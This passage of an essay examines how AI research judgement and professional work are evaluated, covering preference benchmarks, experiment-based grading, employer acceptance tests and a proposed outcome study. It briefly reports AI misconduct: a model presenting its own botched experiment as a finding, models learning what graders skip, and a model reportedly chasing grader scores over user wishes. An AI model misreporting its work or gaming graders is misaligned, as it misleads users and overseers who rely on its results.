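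To get more comparisons, Baig and colleagues also paired proposals that answered different questions. They kept only pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and they used no proposal more than ten times. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores were higher for the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

The increase from 53% to 77% therefore comes largely from excluding the harder choices. That is sensible for a benchmark, which needs consistent labels, but a funder also has to decide the close cases.

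Recordings of the discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, both of which discussion can fix. The most common cause, at 23%, was that they made different predictions, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, which only an experiment could settle.

### Predicting the researchers' preferences

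Baig and colleagues asked 19 AI models which proposal in each of 92 pairs the researchers had preferred. The best, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. A model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and the best of 19 models guessing independently would be expected to score roughly 60%.

However, Fable 5 was probably doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. So it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question better, despite instructions in the scoring guide not to focus on that. They scored 17 percentage points higher on those pairs when they couldn't see the question.

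Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents at the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, which makes the ranking of models unreliable.

A higher score wouldn't necessarily be an improvement, because the labels record which proposals researchers preferred, not which succeeded. We don't know whether the researchers' 77% or Fable 5's 60% reflects the value of the research. A model that disagrees with the researchers might be forecasting better than they are. In Si and colleagues' study, experts' forecasts of which AI ideas would work had little or no correlation with the later scores.

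To test the scores, someone would have to carry out the proposals regardless of their scores and check whether the preferred ones did better. Baig and colleagues based most of the questions on real proposals from an Anthropic fellowship, whose projects take one or two researchers four months and can use $15,000 of computing a month. At that rate, carrying out all 50 proposals would take at least 200 months of work and up to $3 million of computing.

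### Grading experiments by their results

AI systems can now run many experiments themselves, which makes it easier to grade a research decision by its result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses this kind of grading to measure how well a model chooses experiments for a given problem. Its eight tasks include selecting training data for a language model and modelling people's preferences.

The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A separate model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The tested model then plans the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours have passed. Because Opus 4.8 writes all the code, a tested model gains nothing from being able to write better code.

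Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same job under the same limits, with at least two experts on each task. The best human attempt at each task became the standard. They compare a model with that attempt by

compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score / model's computing time to reach the same score,

where the score is the lower of the two final results. If the expert needed 20 hours and the model needed 10, the multiplier is 2.

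Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computing as the best expert attempt. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An Opus 5.5 run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human attempt.

A persuasive description of an experiment doesn't count here unless the experiment works, so polish should matter much less than when readers compare work. But the result is a test score that arrives within days. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to check and give quick feedback, and they say this may make AI progress look faster than it is in research generally. The model also doesn't choose the problem, and reviewers of proposals mainly have to judge that choice.

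Anyone who grades AI work by its results must still choose which result to count. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. If we ignore computing time and compare only final scores with the expert's, performance has doubled about every 15 months, with no acceleration. The same experiments therefore give very different estimates of how fast models are improving, depending on the measure.

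The choice of task matters as much as the choice of measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. These early results cover only one technique, but they suggest that choosing good experiments on a set problem is different from discovering a new method.

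### Learning from roads not taken

Results can also come from records of past work, without new experiments. AI agents often attempt the same task several times, and two attempts may start alike, then take different directions, with one succeeding and the other failing. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such records to make a test in *The Tasteful Agent*. They cut the record off where the attempts diverged and asked another model which direction to take. The right answer was the direction that had led to the better result. They also used single attempts in which an agent gave up on one direction and succeeded with another.

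The test has 502 questions, 390 from software engineering and 112 from machine-learning research. Each model answers every question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and must be right both times, so guessing would score 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7% but was near chance on TASTE. The tasks are very different, but the gap is a reason not to assume that agreeing with experts and predicting results are the same ability.

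Pan and colleagues also sorted the questions by how soon the evidence for the better direction appears. When a decisive fact was already in the record, the 14 models averaged 62.3%. When the evidence required a completed check or more substantial later work, they averaged 21.0%, no better than guessing. Two models tested with more reasoning did not improve noticeably.

This fits the idea that early judgments are least useful when value emerges late. But an AI model with access to the right answer judged how early the evidence appeared. It may have been more likely to find early evidence for questions that are easy for AI models in general, which would exaggerate the pattern.

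A single pair of attempts can also give the wrong label. Suppose the better direction succeeds 70% of the time and the worse one 40%. When only one of the two succeeds, it is the better direction only 78% of the time. Pan and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping a question only if several AI judges agree with its label after seeing the whole record. Two human reviewers also checked the labels, and 170 of their 172 definite judgments matched. But the reviewers, like the AI judges, had seen the outcomes, and people who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by the result.

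Companies usually have no record of how different versions of a professional document performed. A company asks for one market analysis, uses it and never learns what would have happened with another. It could create such a record by giving different versions of routine documents to different offices.

### Would an employer accept it?

A less demanding approach is to ask whether the work is good enough for the person who requested it. Epoch AI did this in October 2026 with 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, short research reports and planning research. Six models each received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

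In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Yet on every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or asked for changes.

The two figures are compatible because a deliverable usually has to meet all its criteria. If it has ten and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, only about 1% of deliverables will meet all ten. If the model meets each one 95% of the time, about 60% will. The average score can therefore rise for a long time before the model saves an employer any work, and then usable work can become common quickly.

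Knowing what the work is for can help a grader notice mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone comparing two neat reports might miss this, but a researcher planning the main experiment has a strong reason to ask why so many answers are missing.

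Hong and colleagues also describe a task they dropped from the test, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one in one try, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Continued use is some evidence of later value, but it is weak evidence if nobody records how often staff have to correct the charts. For the remaining tasks, people at Epoch still judge the work by reading it. Their verdicts would be stronger evidence if Epoch published some of the deliverables it accepted and counted the corrections.

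Eleven tasks at one organisation can't represent professional work in general. Still, newer models haven't changed the result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects such as animation, architecture and web apps, and its evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the AI's work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. On GDPval, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons. Both tests measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, so much of the gap between GPT-5.5's two scores probably comes from the choice of tasks. A high win rate on one set of tasks is therefore poor evidence about the quality of other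 kinds of work, let alone how that work fares in use.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect models that improve on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar benchmark to become more useful in practice. They also point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do whole jobs. Their expectation is reasonable, but testing it would require comparing models' scores with what later happened to the work the models produced.

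### Cheaper changes to a blind comparison

Developers who can't follow up every deliverable can still get more useful information from graders. They could start by having different people grade correctness and presentation, because when one grader gives both scores, style can still affect the score for accuracy. One person would check facts and calculations in a plain version of the work, and another would judge whether the finished version is easy to use.

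This costs more. Layout is also sometimes part of the substance, as when a chart has a misleading axis, and then the person checking facts has to see the original.

Graders also need time to check claims, preferably chosen at random. If a report makes 60 claims and three are wrong, a grader who checks ten at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one error, and one who checks 30 has an 88% chance. Random choice also helps if developers train a model on the grades, because the model can't learn which claims graders usually skip. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model may have learned which tests students usually wrote.

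A grader could also state a forecast, such as an 80% chance that a new concierge will book five test stays correctly using the golf club's PDF. Forecasters predicted replications fairly well when asked about specific events, though it isn't certain that the form of the question was the reason. The main benefit of a forecast is that it can turn out to be wrong. A common way to mark forecasts is the Brier score,

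(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the concierge succeeds and 0.64 if the concierge fails. Lower is better, and a grader who always answers 50% will score 0.25. After enough follow-ups, a developer would know which graders do better than that and could give their judgments more weight.

Finally, the person who used a deliverable could rate it again a few months later. In the RLHS experiment, participants' ratings fell sharply after they learned that a chatbot had led them to a poor purchase. A second rating takes little effort, but it can be unfair to the writer. If the golf club loses members because of bad weather, a manager may rate the booking procedure lower, so the user should record specific problems as well as a general opinion.

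### Why an automated grader repeats people's mistakes

All of these steps require people, so developers have a reason to train an automated grader, as the GDPval team did. The grader is trained to predict which work people prefer. If polish influences people's choices, a grader that ignores polish will predict those choices less accurately, so training pushes the grader toward the same error.

Making an automated grader agree with experts as often as possible can make their error more consistent. Suppose experts compare 100 pairs of reports, each with one that is plain and correct and one that is polished but has a hidden mistake. They choose the polished report in 70 pairs and the correct one in 30. If the grader can't tell which 30 pairs those are, it will agree with the experts most often by always choosing the polished report. It will then agree with them 70% of the time, which is close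 to how often experts agreed with one another in GDPval, but it will be wrong about all 100 pairs.

More examples won't help, because they contain the same mistake. A developer who checks the automated grader only against more expert preferences won't notice.

An automated grader may also have weaknesses that a model can exploit. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks, based on impression rather than measurement, that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will score highly, even when the user wants something else (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

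Training a model on results avoids copying readers' preferences. Pan and colleagues trained a model on the reasoning of another model that had been told which direction worked. The trained model made better decisions on new tasks and solved more software problems. The same could be done for professional documents if enough of them had known outcomes. Even a small set of such documents would show whether an automated grader predicts anything beyond approval.

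### A study that would test the ratings

A study of professional work could collect such outcomes directly. It would start with deliverables, such as booking procedures, sales spreadsheets and training manuals, that AI and humans had produced for the same tasks. Several experts would rate each one blind, and the organisers would seal the ratings so that nobody using the work could see them.

Next, the organisers would assign the deliverables to offices at random. If managers could choose, they would probably give the most impressive ones to their best staff or most important clients, and the ratings would seem to predict success partly for that reason. Offices would also have to use poorly rated work, to avoid the range restriction that weakens studies of funded grants. The study should therefore leave out care plans and other work where a mistake could hurt someone. A safety check could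 remove other dangerous deliverables, as long as the organisers report how many it removed and how experts had rated them.

The organisers would choose which outcomes to measure before anyone used the work. For the booking procedure, these might be the share of stays entered correctly over six months and the time needed to train a new concierge. For a spreadsheet, they might be the errors found and the time taken to add new data. Users will repair faults as they go, so the study would have to record how long they spend on repairs. Otherwise a bad procedure that an employee rewrote would look like a good one.

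Errors per month and training time use different units, so each result would be compared with the average for that kind of task. Six months later, users would rate the work again. New experts who don't know how it fared would also rate it, to show whether opinions had changed only because different people were judging.

### How many deliverables it would take

The size of the study depends on the weakest correlation worth detecting. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real correlation *r*, the number of deliverables is approximately

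*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / *z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)).

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a correlation of 0.2, *z* is 0.2027, so

*n* = (2.80 / 0.2027)² + 3 ≈ 194.

| Correlation to detect | Deliverables needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 780 |
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 29 |

These figures treat every deliverable as separate evidence. If several share a task or an office, the study will need more.

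An observed correlation of 0.2 could still matter. It would reflect a true correlation of about 0.4 if three experts graded each deliverable, each as reliable as an Austrian grant reviewer, and the outcome measure had a reliability of 0.5.

Using nine experts instead of three would raise the observed correlation to about 0.25 and reduce the number of deliverables needed from 194 to about 127. It would also require about 560 more ratings, which would take about 1,000 hours if each took 109 minutes, as comparisons did for GDPval graders new to a task. The extra experts would save time overall only if following up one deliverable took more than about 15 hours.

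A study of 194 deliverables would be less informative about whether ratings are equally fair to AI and human work. With 97 of each, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average outcomes only if that difference was at least 0.4 standard deviations. That is enough to detect a large failure, such as AI work that gets higher ratings but does much worse in use. But if ratings correlated with outcomes at 0.4 for human work and 0.2 for AI work, reliably detecting the difference between those correlations would take about 325 deliverables of each kind.

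Developers would probably have replaced the AI models before the six months were over. The results would still show how well experts had judged those models' work, but work from a newer model trained on expert approval might be harder to judge. The organisers could therefore keep the same tasks and outcome measures and add new AI work each year to see whether the correlation between ratings and outcomes was falling.
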